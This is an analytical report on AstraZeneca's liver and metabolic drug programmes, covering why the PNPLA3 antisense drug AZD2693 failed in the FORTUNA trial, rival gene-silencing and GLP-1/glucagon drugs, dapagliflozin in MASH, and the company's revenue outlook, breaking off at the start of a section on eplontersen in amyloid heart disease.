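AZD2693, which AstraZeneca developed with the American company Ionis, is an antisense oligonucleotide. This is a short synthetic strand of genetic material whose sequence matches part of one messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene that a cell reads to make a protein. The strand binds to the messenger RNA for PNPLA3, and an enzyme called RNase H1 then cuts it up. Chemists attached a sugar called GalNAc to get the drug into the liver, because GalNAc fits a receptor on hepatocytes, the liver's main cells.

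Armisen, Rauschecker and colleagues (2025), in *AZD2693, a PNPLA3 antisense oligonucleotide, for the treatment of MASH*, reported two randomised phase 1 trials in people with two copies of the variant. The first gave single doses of 2 to 110 mg to volunteers who were overweight or mildly obese but otherwise healthy. The second gave three monthly doses of 25, 50 or 80 mg to people whose livers were at least 7% fat on an MRI scan. The drug's half-life was 14 to 33 days, long enough for monthly injections.

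The drug clearly reached its target. The 80 mg dose reduced PNPLA3 messenger RNA in the liver by 89%, and *Emerging Perspectives in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that it reduced the protein by 63%. Two blood markers of inflammation, C-reactive protein and interleukin 6, also fell compared with placebo. Polyunsaturated fats in the blood rose with the dose, which is consistent with the liver releasing fats that I148M had caused it to retain.

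The effect on liver fat was smaller. At week 12, liver fat had fallen by 7.6% on 25 mg and 12.2% on 50 mg, after subtracting the change on placebo. These are probably percentages of the starting amount, in which case the 50 mg dose would lower liver fat from 15% to about 13%. Trials in MASH often count a patient as a responder only if liver fat falls by at least 30%.

Nobody stopped treatment because of side effects, and the trials' doctors attributed no serious ones to the drug. Liver enzyme levels in the blood did rise with the dose, but the researchers considered the increases acceptable and concluded that the results supported further development.

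### The FORTUNA trial

FORTUNA, AstraZeneca's phase 2b trial, began in March 2023, well before the company published the phase 1 results. According to its registration, *A Study to Evaluate AZD2693* (2023), patients had to be 18 to 75 years old, have MASH and F2 or F3 fibrosis on biopsy, and carry the variant. The registration did not require two copies. Patients received monthly injections of a placebo or one of two doses of AZD2693, and had a second biopsy after 52 weeks. The main endpoint was MASH resolution without worsening of fibrosis, and the trial also measured the standard fibrosis endpoint.

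AstraZeneca planned to enroll 180 patients and enrolled 220. On 6 November 2025, it disclosed in its third-quarter results that it had dropped the drug, which was "discontinued due to efficacy", as quoted by Fierce Biotech. The trial's dates suggest that it ran to its planned end, although some accounts say the company discontinued it. AstraZeneca's *A study to evaluate AZD2693* lists the trial as complete, with the main data collected by 14 July 2025 and the last visits on 29 September. Those dates are 11 weeks apart, which is about the length of the 12-week follow-up in the trial's design.

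Two weeks after the disclosure, AstraZeneca gave a slightly fuller reason. Companies that plan to seek European approval must normally agree to study their drug in children, and must notify the regulator if they abandon it. On 21 November, AstraZeneca cited "lack of efficacy and an unfavourable benefit-risk profile" in the European Medicines Agency's *Notification of discontinuation of a paediatric development*. The second phrase could mean that FORTUNA found a new safety problem, perhaps related to the rising liver enzymes in phase 1, but it need not, because any drug with no benefit and some side effects has an unfavourable benefit-risk profile.

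AstraZeneca does not appear to have published any figures from FORTUNA, so it is unclear whether AZD2693 did no better than placebo or did somewhat better but too little to compete with resmetirom and semaglutide. If the company divided the 220 patients equally, each group had about 73. A comparison of two groups that size would have had nearly a 90% chance of detecting an effect on MASH resolution as large as resmetirom's, but only about a 43% chance of detecting an effect on fibrosis as large as resmetirom's. FORTUNA could therefore easily have missed a modest reduction in scarring, but it is much less likely to have missed a useful effect on MASH resolution, its main endpoint.

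### Competing explanations for the failure

Crespo and colleagues consider the cause unresolved but suggest that advanced fibrosis may be hard to reverse, treatment may have begun too late, or a year may have been too short. These are reasonable explanations for the scarring results, but they fit the main endpoint poorly because MASH can resolve without any change in scarring. Resmetirom resolved MASH in 52 weeks in patients at almost the same stages of disease, and efruxifermin improved scarring at F2 and F3 within 24 weeks. Time or stage could explain the result only if PNPLA3 silencing works more slowly than those drugs or matters less once the disease is established.

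The latter is quite possible. People with I148M have carried it since conception, so genetic studies measure the effect of decades of exposure to the altered protein. By the time a patient reaches F3, insulin resistance, inflammation and scar tissue may be enough to sustain the disease, so removing one of its original causes may change little. A drug for the same target might still work in people who have the variant and a fatty liver but little scarring. However, their disease progresses so slowly that a trial would take many years.

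Too little silencing is a less convincing explanation for the failure. Three 80 mg doses cut the protein by only 63%, but the level would probably have kept falling over a year of injections. Liver cells destroy I148M slowly, so old protein would have lingered after they nearly stopped making new protein. However, the registration does not list FORTUNA's two doses, so AstraZeneca may have used less than 80 mg.

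Results from a rival drug suggest that AZD2693 was weak. JNJ-75220795 also silences PNPLA3, and in phase 1 its higher doses reduced liver fat by up to 40% at 12 weeks in people with two copies, according to the review *Genetic Predisposition to MASLD*. That is about three times the effect of AZD2693 at 50 mg. The trials were small and separate, so the true difference could be much smaller.

The drug in the same rival trial also had no effect on liver fat in people with one copy. Half of the PNPLA3 in their livers is normal, so they have less of the harmful protein to remove. FORTUNA admitted people with one copy, and they were probably the majority unless AstraZeneca made a special effort to recruit patients with two. If 40% of the patients had two copies, and MASH resolved in 20 percentage points more of them on the drug than on placebo, but the drug did nothing for the rest, the overall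 benefit would be only 8 points, which a trial of this size would usually miss.

But AstraZeneca knew which patients had two copies and could have analyzed their results separately. If AZD2693 had worked well in that group, the company would have had good reason to run another trial in such patients, as its rivals are doing. Instead it dropped the drug, which suggests the results were poor there too, although results from perhaps 90 people split across three arms would have been hard to interpret.

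The drug may also have acted in the wrong cells. Stellate cells, which produce the scar tissue, also make PNPLA3. In 2017, Francesca Bruschi and colleagues found that human stellate cells with I148M showed more scar-forming activity than those without it. GalNAc carries drugs mainly into hepatocytes, so AZD2693 could have cleared the altered protein there but left it in stellate cells. This would help explain a lack of effect on scarring. It would do less to explain why the drug failed to resolve MASH, which pathologists judge mostly by the state of the hepatocytes and the inflammation around them.

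On the available evidence, AZD2693 most likely failed because silencing PNPLA3 in hepatocytes removed too little fat to resolve MASH within a year, even though the gene helps cause the disease. Mixing patients with one and two copies of the risk variant probably weakened the result further. AstraZeneca could test this by publishing FORTUNA's results separately for each group.

### The other PNPLA3 drugs

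Several companies are still working on the target. Most of their drugs are small interfering RNAs (siRNAs), which are double-stranded. They destroy messenger RNA using a different part of the cell's machinery than antisense drugs do, and their effects usually last longer. The table shows where each programme stood in May 2026, according to Crespo and colleagues.

| Drug | Company | Type | Status |
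|---|---|---|---|
| JNJ-75220795 (ARO-PNPLA3) | Madrigal, under a 2026 licence | siRNA | Moving from phase 1 to phase 2 |
| Pivicasiran (ALN-PNP) | Alnylam and Regeneron | siRNA | Phase 2a |
| LY3849891 | Eli Lilly | siRNA | Phase 1 |
| AMG 609 | Amgen | siRNA | Phase 1 complete, little published |
| PF-07853578 | Pfizer | Tablet | Phase 1 in volunteers |

Madrigal's decision is the most interesting, because it licensed its drug after AstraZeneca announced that AZD2693 did not work. Madrigal already sells resmetirom and evidently thinks the target is worth another attempt, although it may have seen no more of FORTUNA's results than the public has. The pivicasiran trial avoids one of FORTUNA's possible mistakes by enrolling only people with two copies of the variant. It also tests the drug with and without medicines that act on the GLP-1 and GIP hormone receptors, so it may show whether silencing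 PNPLA3 adds anything to a treatment many patients will already be taking.

None of these programmes has reported a biopsy result, so FORTUNA, which had a negative result, is still the only test of whether silencing PNPLA3 helps people with MASH.

### How often genetically supported targets succeed

The failure seems to conflict with a well-known finding in drug research. In 2015 Matthew Nelson and colleagues calculated that choosing targets with genetic support could double a drug's chance of success. Eric Minikel, Nelson and colleagues repeated the analysis with more data in *Nature* in 2024. They checked whether genetic studies linked the gene for each drug's target to the disease the drug was meant to treat, or to a very similar one. Drugs with such a link were 2.6 times as likely to go from phase 1 to launch as drugs without one.

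AstraZeneca had found the same pattern in its own research. In 2014 David Cook and colleagues reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. Among projects that reached phase 2, 73% of those with a genetic link between target and disease were still active or had succeeded, compared with 43% of those without one. The review has shaped how AstraZeneca chooses projects since, and AZD2693 fits its recommendations.

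Drugs with genetic support are still more likely to fail than succeed. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If that is the rate without genetic support, the rate with it would be 2.6 times as high, or 26%, and the other 74% would fail. One more failure is therefore almost no evidence against the finding, because it had a 74% chance of happening if genetic support helps as much as Minikel and colleagues estimate, and a 90% chance if it does not help at all.

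Genetic evidence is most convincing when a natural mutation has the same effect the drug would have. People who inherit a broken copy of PCSK9, a gene that raises LDL cholesterol, have low cholesterol and few heart attacks, and drugs that block PCSK9 turned out to have the same effects. The case for silencing PNPLA3 was less direct. It rested on evidence that people with a harmful protein become ill, which did not show that removing the protein in middle age would make them well.

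Minikel and colleagues found the largest advantage, 3.7 times, for genes that cause inherited diseases by themselves. Such a gene is more likely to be the main cause of a disease, rather than one of many causes. Some cardiomyopathies are caused by a single gene, but MASH is not. More than forty places in the genome affect the risk of MASLD, as do weight, diet and diabetes.

A larger and more expensive trial in heart disease had a similar result in November 2026. It tested Novartis's antisense drug pelacarsen, which lowers lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle whose level is mostly inherited. *Trial Tuesday* (Mishra, 2026) calls Lp(a) a strong genetic risk factor for heart disease. Pelacarsen reduced it by 78.4% in a trial of 8,322 patients with cardiovascular disease, most of whom were on other treatment, but patients taking it had as many heart attacks, strokes and other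 major events as those on placebo (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events*). As with PNPLA3, a lifelong difference in risk did not mean that late treatment would help.

Other genes might still make better MASH targets than PNPLA3. About one person in 700 has a disabled copy of CIDEB, a gene that helps liver cells store fat in droplets. These people have roughly half the usual risk of fatty liver disease and of cirrhosis not caused by alcohol, which is the same kind of genetic evidence that supported PCSK9 as a drug target. *Single Dose of CIDEB siRNA Normalizes Liver Fat in MASLD* (Taubel, 2026) reports that one injection of an siRNA against CIDEB reduced liver fat by 58% to 80% at week 36 and brought it down to normal in 62% of recipients. That reduction in liver fat is several times larger than AZD2693's, but nobody yet knows whether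 the treatment will also reduce scarring.

### HSD17B13, the next genetic target

AstraZeneca has also worked on HSD17B13, another gene whose protein sits on fat droplets in liver cells. In 2018 Noura Abul-Husn and colleagues reported that a common variant, which cuts the protein short, protects the liver. The risk of liver disease not caused by alcohol was 17% lower in people with one copy of the variant and 30% lower in people with two. For cirrhosis not caused by alcohol, the risk was 26% lower with one copy and 49% lower with two. A drug that blocked the protein would mimic the variant's effect, so the genetic case is more direct than it was for PNPLA3. But mice without the gene did not gain the same protection, which is one reason for doubt.

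BioWorld's *Articles Tagged with ''Astrazeneca AB''* lists two reports, dated 6 and 10 June 2025, on AstraZeneca patents for HSD17B13 inhibitors. The possible uses listed in the patents include MASH, alcohol-related liver disease, fibrosis and cirrhosis. FORTUNA was still collecting data that June, so the trial's failure did not prompt the company's work on HSD17B13. The patents show only that AstraZeneca's chemists had been working on the target, since companies patent many compounds they never test in people.

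GSK is further ahead with gatuzosiran, an siRNA it first called GSK4532990. In early trials, the drug reduced HSD17B13 messenger RNA in the liver by an average of 78.6%, according to *Predicting response to GLP-1–based therapy in MASLD/MASH*. Crespo and colleagues give 93.4%, which may be for the highest dose alone. Blood levels of ALT, a liver enzyme, fell by 42%. Sanyal, Taubel and colleagues reported in *Phase I randomized double-blind study of an RNA interference therapeutic targeting HSD17B13* that Alnylam's rapirosiran, a similar drug, caused no liver injury in phase 1, and that its most common drug-related side effect was a mild reaction at the injection site. Rapirosiran has since entered phase 2.

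The important test is GSK's phase 2b trial, HORIZON, which enrolled 284 people with F3 or F4 fibrosis and treated them for up to 52 weeks. Its main measures in the F3 group are the two standard biopsy endpoints. GSK lists completion dates of 31 January 2026 for the main data and October 2026 for the whole trial, but it does not appear to have published the results.

GSK's pipeline lists suggest the trial's outcome was poor. In April 2026, GSK's *Q1 2026 pipeline assets and clinical trials report* (2026) still listed MASH as the drug's main use. By July, GSK's *Pipeline assets and clinical trials appendix* (2026) listed only alcohol-related liver disease. A company with a clear success in a biopsy trial of F3 patients would be unlikely to drop the disease without comment. However, GSK may simply have preferred its FGF21 drug, efimosfermin, for MASH. The genetics also favour the switch, since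 Abul-Husn and colleagues found that the protective variant reduced the risk of alcohol-related liver disease by 42% with one copy and 53% with two.

If HORIZON did fail, the two best-known genetic targets in MASH have both given disappointing results in patients with established scarring. AstraZeneca would then have more reason to pay insitro for less familiar targets and to ask for evidence that a target still matters after scarring has begun.

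## AstraZeneca's remaining drugs for liver and metabolic disease

After AZD2693 failed, AstraZeneca had two early-stage drugs aimed at liver scarring in its clinical pipeline. It was spending far more on obesity and diabetes. Its weight-loss tablet, elecoglipron, entered phase 3 in 2026, and that January the company agreed to pay China's CSPC $1.2 billion upfront for rights to a group of obesity injections. Drugs that reduce weight often help the liver too, but the main trials of these drugs measure weight and blood sugar.

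The table combines AstraZeneca's *Clinical Trials Appendix* (2026), a project list dated 10 February, with *AZ 4Q25* (2026), a memo by the diabetes newsletter Close Concerns on the results AstraZeneca published that day. Elecoglipron's entry also includes its progress after that date.

| Drug | How it works | Disease | Stage | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elecoglipron (AZD5004) | Tablet that activates the GLP-1 receptor | Obesity, type 2 diabetes | Phase 3 | Phase 2b succeeded |
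| AZD6234 | Imitates the hormone amylin | Obesity | Phase 2b | Due in the first half of 2026 |
| AZD9550 with AZD6234 | Adds GLP-1 and glucagon activity to amylin | Obesity | Phase 2b | Due in the second half of 2026 |
| AZD9550 alone | Activates the GLP-1 and glucagon receptors | Overweight and obesity | Phase 1 | Due in 2027 |
| AZD2389 | Blocks FAP, an enzyme found in scar tissue | MASH | Phase 2 | Due in late 2025 |
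| AZD3974 | "Anti-inflammatory and anti-fibrotic", target not named | Cirrhosis | Phase 1 | No date given |

### Cotadutide and the switch to a weekly drug

AstraZeneca was once much further ahead in MASH. Its lead drug was cotadutide, a daily injection that activates the receptors for both GLP-1 and glucagon. The pancreas releases the hormone glucagon when blood sugar is low, and it acts mainly on the liver, which then releases stored sugar. Activating the glucagon receptor alone would harm someone with diabetes, so drugmakers also activate the GLP-1 receptor, which raises insulin and reduces appetite.

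Glucagon is useful in MASH because it also makes the liver burn fat. When it binds to its receptor, the liver cell makes acetyl-CoA carboxylase, the enzyme that produces malonyl-CoA, less active. The cell builds fatty acids from malonyl-CoA, which also blocks CPT1, the protein that lets fatty acids into the mitochondria. With less malonyl-CoA, the cell makes less fat and burns more of what it already has.

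Early results with cotadutide fitted this account. In 2021 Rajaa Nahra and colleagues reported a 54-week trial in 834 people with type 2 diabetes who were overweight or obese. Those on the highest dose lost about 5% of their weight, compared with about 3% on liraglutide, an older daily GLP-1 drug. Cotadutide improved liver enzymes and several blood markers of scarring relative to placebo, but liraglutide did not.

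AstraZeneca dropped cotadutide in April 2023, after it had already started a combined phase 2 and phase 3 trial in MASH. It preferred AZD9550, which activates the same two receptors but is injected weekly rather than daily. This was a sound choice, since few patients would choose a daily injection over weekly semaglutide. But AstraZeneca had to start again in phase 1, and the results of AZD9550's CONTEMPO trial, in 118 adults, are now expected in 2027 instead of late 2026.

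It is also unclear whether AstraZeneca still plans to develop AZD9550 for MASH. In November 2025 Fierce Biotech reported that the company was assessing a phase 1 GLP-1 drug for the disease, and Close Concerns lists AZD9550 under MASH. But AstraZeneca's own February list includes the drug only for obesity. The larger trial, ASCEND, tests AZD9550 together with AZD6234 in 377 people, according to AstraZeneca's *A Phase IIb Randomised, Double-blind, Placebo-controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy, Safety*. Participants must have a weight-related condition, which can be high blood pressure, abnormal blood lipids or sleep apnoea, but not liver disease.

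AstraZeneca's *A Phase I, Multicentre, Single-Dose, Non-Randomised, Open-Label, Parallel-Group Study* describes giving single doses of AZD9550 and AZD6234 to 28 people, some with severe liver impairment. Companies run studies like this for many drugs to learn whether patients with poor liver function need a different dose, so this one is only weak evidence that a MASH programme will follow.

### What efinopegdutide achieved

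Merck & Co.'s efinopegdutide shows what AstraZeneca may have given up. Like AZD9550, this weekly injection activates the GLP-1 and glucagon receptors. Schattenberg (2026), in *Efinopegdutide Improves MASH Resolution, Fibrosis in Phase 2b Trial*, presented results from its biopsy trial that November. The trial divided 381 adults with F2 or F3 fibrosis equally among three doses of the drug, a placebo and semaglutide, and repeated their biopsies after 52 weeks.

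| Treatment | MASH resolved, fibrosis no worse | Fibrosis improved, MASH no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 13% | 21% |
| Efinopegdutide 4 mg | 56% | 43% |
| Efinopegdutide 7 mg | 63% | 52% |
| Efinopegdutide 10 mg | 61% | 34% |
| Semaglutide 2.4 mg | 53% | 25% |

The share of patients whose fibrosis improved was 30 percentage points higher on the 7 mg dose than on placebo (95% confidence interval 15 to 44). About three people would need to take that dose for a year for one more person's fibrosis to improve by a stage, compared with about nine for resmetirom.

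The 7 mg figure probably overstates the drug's benefit. The highest dose improved fibrosis less than the lowest, and its benefit over placebo could be due to chance. Side effects made 11% of patients on 10 mg stop treatment, compared with 3% to 4% on the other doses, but a gap of 7 or 8 points is too small to explain an 18-point drop in the fibrosis response. Chance probably raised the 7 mg result, lowered the 10 mg result, or both. Averaged over the three doses, the benefit is about 22 points. That is still more than semaglutide's 14 points in ESSENCE, although only 37% of patients in the efinopegdutide trial had F3 fibrosis, compared with over two-thirds in ESSENCE.

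Semaglutide did surprisingly poorly in Merck's trial, beating placebo on fibrosis by only 4 points. With about 76 people in each group, a rough confidence interval runs from 9 points worse than placebo to 17 points better, so the result does not contradict ESSENCE. The 27-point gap between semaglutide and the 7 mg dose is harder to attribute to chance. But the patients on semaglutide knew what they were taking, and Schattenberg cautioned that the trial did not directly compare the two drugs on its main endpoint, MASH resolution.

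An earlier trial gives better evidence that glucagon itself helps. Fierce Biotech's *Merck's efinopegdutide bests Ozempic in tease of phase 2 NASH data* reports that, in a randomised trial of 145 people, liver fat fell by 72.7% after 24 weeks on efinopegdutide and by 42.3% on semaglutide. Patients lost similar amounts of weight, about 8.5% on efinopegdutide and 7.1% on semaglutide, so weight loss cannot explain most of the difference. Schattenberg attributes the extra benefit to glucagon receptors on liver cells and on immune cells in the liver. He suggests that patients whose livers remain diseased on a GLP-1 drug could switch to one that also activates the glucagon receptor.

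Several other companies have drugs in this class. HCPLive reported that in a new analysis of a phase 2 trial of Boehringer Ingelheim's survodutide, MASH and fibrosis improved even in patients who lost less than 5% of their weight. *Pemvidutide positively IMPACTs patients with MASH* (Soliven) describes improvements in liver stiffness and ELF score with pemvidutide, which is equally active at the two receptors. *Zabopegdutide shows 62.5% MASH resolution rate at 48 weeks* (Myshko, 2026) reports that fibrosis improved in half of those taking zabopegdutide, but only patients who had kept to their treatment had the final biopsy. The percentages are consistent with as few as eight people on the drug and 19 on placebo.

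AZD9550 would therefore enter a crowded class several years behind its rivals. But their results make it more likely to work in MASH, if AstraZeneca decides to test it there.

### AZD2389 and AZD3974: the drugs aimed at scarring

AZD2389 blocks fibroblast activation protein (FAP), an enzyme that is scarce in most healthy adult tissue. Stellate cells make FAP when they turn into scar-producing cells, so the drug should act mostly where scar is forming. FAP also cuts and inactivates FGF21, the hormone that efruxifermin mimics. Blocking FAP could leave more of the body's own FGF21 in circulation, although people with MASH may respond poorly to FGF21.

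AstraZeneca tested AZD2389 in BORANA, a phase 2 trial designed mainly to check safety in 40 adults with liver fibrosis or compensated cirrhosis. Fierce Biotech expected results by the end of 2025, but AstraZeneca does not appear to have published any. The company still listed the drug in February 2026, so it had not dropped it by then. Even good results would be weak evidence that the drug reduces scarring, because a trial of 40 people is too small to distinguish a moderate effect from the improvement that is common on placebo.

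AZD3974, a newer drug, entered phase 1 between November 2025 and February 2026. AstraZeneca had therefore chosen to work on cirrhosis, and had a target in mind, at least eight months before it signed with insitro. The company has said little about the drug beyond the description in the table.

AstraZeneca has also abandoned mitiperstat, a drug aimed at inflammation. It blocks myeloperoxidase, an enzyme that some immune cells use to make bleach-like chemicals, which kill microbes but also damage nearby tissue. Close Concerns reports that AstraZeneca ended the drug's 90-person MASH trial in late 2024, citing "strategic portfolio prioritization". Companies use that phrase for many reasons, from weak data to budget changes, so the decision provides little evidence about whether myeloperoxidase was a good target.

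### Elecoglipron, AZD6234 and the CSPC deal

AstraZeneca licensed elecoglipron from the Shanghai company Eccogene in November 2023 for $185 million upfront. When AstraZeneca (2023) reported its results that month, Soriot was already thinking of using the drug alone and in combinations. Semaglutide is a peptide, which the gut mostly destroys, so its tablet form needs a special ingredient and must be taken on an empty stomach. Elecoglipron is a small synthetic molecule that survives digestion and should be easier to combine with other drugs in a single tablet.

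AstraZeneca (2026) reported that people with obesity or excess weight in the phase 2b VISTA trial lost an average of 10.5% of their weight in 26 weeks, compared with 0.6% on placebo. On the 75 mg dose, the loss reached 11.8% at 36 weeks and had not levelled off. In SOLSTICE, a phase 2b trial in type 2 diabetes, HbA1c fell by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.2 on placebo. The company then started six phase 3 trials in obesity and diabetes in the second quarter of 2026, according to Euronext's *AstraZeneca beats second quarter profit expectations holds outlook*.

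Elecoglipron would probably help people with MASH. It activates the same receptor as semaglutide. Patients on semaglutide in ESSENCE also lost an average of 10.5% of their weight, although that took 72 weeks and more than half of them had diabetes, which makes weight harder to lose. Regulators would still want a trial in MASH patients, and by the time AstraZeneca finished one, its tablet could be competing with cheap copies of semaglutide.

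AZD6234 imitates amylin, a hormone that the pancreas releases along with insulin after a meal. Amylin acts on the brain to make people feel full and slows stomach emptying. Because amylin and GLP-1 act on different receptors, patients may lose more weight on AZD6234 and a GLP-1 drug together than on either alone. AstraZeneca is testing that idea in ASCEND and in a smaller trial, ARAY, which adds AZD6234 to the GLP-1 drugs that 64 people with diabetes already take. The company expected results from APRICUS, a 262-person trial of AZD6234 alone, in the first half of 2026, but its half-year report in July did not include any. Amylin has no well-established direct effect on the liver, so any benefit in MASH would come mainly from weight loss.

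The CSPC agreement adds injections that patients might need only once a month. The most advanced of these drugs activates the receptors for GLP-1 and GIP, another gut hormone, and was about to enter phase 1. Furlong (2026) describes the deal in *AstraZeneca Sees Further Growth, Lifted by Cancer Drugs* as a way to obtain new dosing technology. The upfront payment of $1.2 billion is 30 times what AstraZeneca later paid insitro. AstraZeneca could owe up to $3.5 billion more as the drugs pass through development and approval, plus further payments if they sell well.

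On the February results call, Stephen Scala, an analyst at TD Cowen, questioned this spending. He described obesity as an intensely competitive market of similar products and asked why AstraZeneca wanted more of it. Ruud Dobber, who heads the company's biopharmaceuticals business, answered that the market was immature, especially outside the United States and Europe. He added that better drugs might preserve muscle and remove more of the fat around the organs. His argument about geography is more persuasive because AstraZeneca already sells dapagliflozin widely outside those two regions. The argument about muscle depends on trials that have not yet produced results.

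### Dapagliflozin in MASH and cirrhosis

Dapagliflozin, which AstraZeneca sells as Farxiga or Forxiga, is a daily tablet for type 2 diabetes, heart failure and chronic kidney disease. The kidneys filter sugar out of the blood and then recover nearly all of it through a transporter called SGLT2. Dapagliflozin blocks the transporter, so some of the sugar leaves in the urine. Blood sugar and insulin fall, and the body burns more fat to make up for the lost energy.

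A Chinese trial known as DEAN tested whether dapagliflozin helps in MASH. Six hospitals enrolled 154 adults between 2018 and 2023 and gave them the drug or a placebo for 48 weeks. The main endpoint was an improvement in the combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooning without worse fibrosis, and 53% of patients on dapagliflozin reached it, compared with 30% on placebo. epocrates' *SGLT2 inhibitor shows promise in treating MASH without worsening fibrosis* also gives results for the two standard endpoints. MASH resolved in 23% of patients on the drug and 8% on placebo, and fibrosis improved in 45% and 20%.

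Doctors have prescribed dapagliflozin for more than a decade, and its 25-point benefit on fibrosis is about twice resmetirom's. But the trial was small, and a rough confidence interval runs from 11 to 39 points. Its patients were also unusual for MASH. According to BMJ Group's *Results support the potential for dapagliflozin to benefit these patients* (2025), their average age was 35, 85% were men, and a third had only F1 fibrosis. The researchers wanted larger and longer trials to confirm the result.

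AstraZeneca has little reason to pay for a phase 3 programme of dapagliflozin in MASH. It would take several years, and generic companies already sell the drug in the United States, so they would collect much of the reward. A public funder would have a better reason, since a cheap tablet that also protects the heart and kidneys would suit many people with MASH, including those who cannot afford resmetirom. An editorial on DEAN by Argentine researchers similarly argued that MASH treatments should ideally offer cardiovascular benefit and be accessible to a broad range of patients.

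AstraZeneca could still earn money by combining dapagliflozin with a newer drug, and it tried this in cirrhosis with zibotentan. Zibotentan blocks the endothelin A receptor, through which the hormone endothelin tightens blood vessels. Relaxing the vessels in a cirrhotic liver might lower the dangerous pressure in the vein that feeds it. But zibotentan can make patients retain fluid, a serious drawback in people prone to fluid in the abdomen. Dapagliflozin increases urine output, which might offset this.

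The ZEAL trial tested the pair in 195 people with cirrhosis and signs of high pressure in that vein. AstraZeneca stopped it in the second quarter of 2025 because of inadequate efficacy. The combination did not lower pressure enough, but this result does not settle whether dapagliflozin helps earlier in the disease. AstraZeneca is still testing the combination for chronic kidney disease in a phase 3 trial of 1,835 people.

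ZEAL and AZD2693 failed within about six months of each other. Counting cotadutide and mitiperstat, AstraZeneca ended four liver programmes between April 2023 and November 2025, two for lack of efficacy and two for reasons it described as strategic.

### The sales AstraZeneca needs to replace

Dapagliflozin brought in $8.4 billion in 2025, but its sales are now falling. Generic versions arrived in Britain in the third quarter of 2025 and, for diabetes, in Japan in the fourth. Medicare's negotiated price, 68% below the old one, took effect in January 2026. AstraZeneca lost its US exclusivity that April, and several companies launched generics within weeks. Chinese hospitals also moved to bulk purchasing, which favours the cheapest supplier.

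In the second quarter of 2026, sales of dapagliflozin fell by 16% from a year earlier, to $1.8 billion. It still accounted for 65% of product revenue in AstraZeneca's cardiovascular, renal and metabolic business, which shrank by 15% while the company as a whole grew by 6%. The US losses are limited because about four-fifths of dapagliflozin's 2025 sales came from other countries.

Soriot plans to sell metabolic drugs together. In February he said that many patients should take a GLP-1 drug and an SGLT2 drug as their "foundation treatment", to reduce weight and protect the heart and kidneys, and that other mechanisms could be added. AstraZeneca's *Elecoglipron, an oral small molecule GLP-1 RA, moves to Phase III programme* (2026) likewise describes a range of weight drugs for use alone or in combination. Elecoglipron's patents would protect a tablet combining it with dapagliflozin for years.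 But doctors could instead prescribe elecoglipron with generic dapagliflozin, so AstraZeneca could not charge much extra for the combined tablet. Soriot told analysts that elecoglipron had to be competitive by itself before he would fund phase 3.

These plans help explain why AstraZeneca would want metabolic drugs, but any drug based on a new insitro target would arrive after 2030, too late to replace dapagliflozin. The company's main financial goal is $80 billion in annual revenue by 2030, and executives have defended it despite several failed trials (Fidler, 2026, *Earnings roundup*). Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $46.9 billion, according to the Chinese financial news report *阿斯利康第三季度营业利润同比增长26%* (东方财富网, 2026). At that pace, the year's total would be about $62.5 billion, and AstraZeneca would need to grow by a little over 6% a year to reach its goal.

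The deal makes more sense as an investment for the 2030s. Aradhana Sarin, AstraZeneca's chief financial officer, said in February that a substantial part of research spending already goes to drugs that will earn little by 2030, because the company expects to lose more patents around then. pharmaphorum's *AZ seeking $1.5bn in annual savings by end-2029* (2026) reports that AstraZeneca also plans to cut annual costs by $1.5 billion and reinvest the money in research.

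Soriot said on the same February call that AstraZeneca did not need to buy proven phase 3 drugs that "cost a fortune", and preferred earlier projects to which it could add value. That preference could explain why it paid insitro $40 million when Novo Nordisk, Roche and GSK had spent billions on FGF21 drugs, though a company that had missed those purchases would be expected to say the same. MASH was not central to AstraZeneca's near-term plans. No MASH drug appeared on its February list of the most valuable results and approvals expected in 2026 and 2027, or among the products that Dobber picked out for their sales potential.

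### What a new target could add

Most of AstraZeneca's metabolic drugs would treat MASH, if at all, by reducing weight, blood sugar or liver fat. A drug aimed at a new target would duplicate elecoglipron and compete with semaglutide if it had the same effects. If it acted on scarring instead, it would complement elecoglipron, and AstraZeneca could sell both parts of the treatment, as it hopes to do with elecoglipron and dapagliflozin.

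The need for new drugs is clearest in cirrhosis, where semaglutide and the combination tested in the ZEAL trial have both failed. AstraZeneca has AZD3974 and perhaps AZD2389 for patients with the condition, but neither has been shown to reduce scarring. Most drugs fail, so two early candidates are a weak basis for a programme.

Efinopegdutide is the main reason to doubt that the gap will last. It acts on metabolism, yet fibrosis improved in about half of the patients on its best dose within a year. If phase 3 trials of this class confirm these results, fewer people at F2 and F3 will need a separate drug for scarring. Merck is also testing efinopegdutide in compensated cirrhosis, and success there would narrow the gap further. A drug from the insitro work would then have to help patients who do not respond to fat-burning treatments, and researchers do not yet know what distinguishes them.

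## Eplontersen: AstraZeneca's failed trial in amyloid heart disease

The largest trial in ATTR-CM tested eplontersen, a gene silencer that AstraZeneca developed with Ionis. In July 2026, the companies announced that the drug had not significantly reduced cardiovascular deaths and events. Doctors know which protein causes ATTR-CM, and eplontersen removed most of it from patients' blood. But more than half of the patients were already taking another drug that acts on the same protein, and eplontersen did not reduce cardiovascular events in that group.

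### How transthyretin stiffens the heart

The liver releases transthyretin (TTR) as a tetramer, a unit of four identical protein chains. Tetramers sometimes break apart into single chains, which are unstable and can misfold. Misfolded chains stick together in long, rigid amyloid fibres. When the fibres collect between heart muscle cells, the walls of the heart thicken and stiffen. The fibres also disrupt the electrical signals that control the heartbeat. Before there were treatments, median survival was two to six years, according to *Eplontersen with and without background transthyretin stabilizers in transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy* (García-Pavía, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026).

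The mutations in inherited ATTR-CM usually make the tetramer break apart more easily. Researchers do not fully understand why normal TTR begins to form amyloid in old age.

Stabilisers bind to the tetramer where thyroid hormone normally sits and hold the four chains together. In 2018 Mathew Maurer and colleagues reported that 29.5% of patients on the stabiliser tafamidis died within 30 months, compared with 42.9% on placebo. Gene silencers act earlier by making the liver produce less TTR. Like AZD2693, both silencers in the table carry the sugar GalNAc, which takes them into liver cells. *Pathophysiology and Comprehensive Pharmacological Management of ATTR Cardiac Amyloidosis*, a 2026 review, estimates that GalNAc makes eplontersen 20 to 30 times as potent. Patients therefore need only 45 mg a month, whereas inotersen, an older antisense drug, required 300 mg a week.

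| Drug | Company | Type | How patients take it | US status in ATTR-CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
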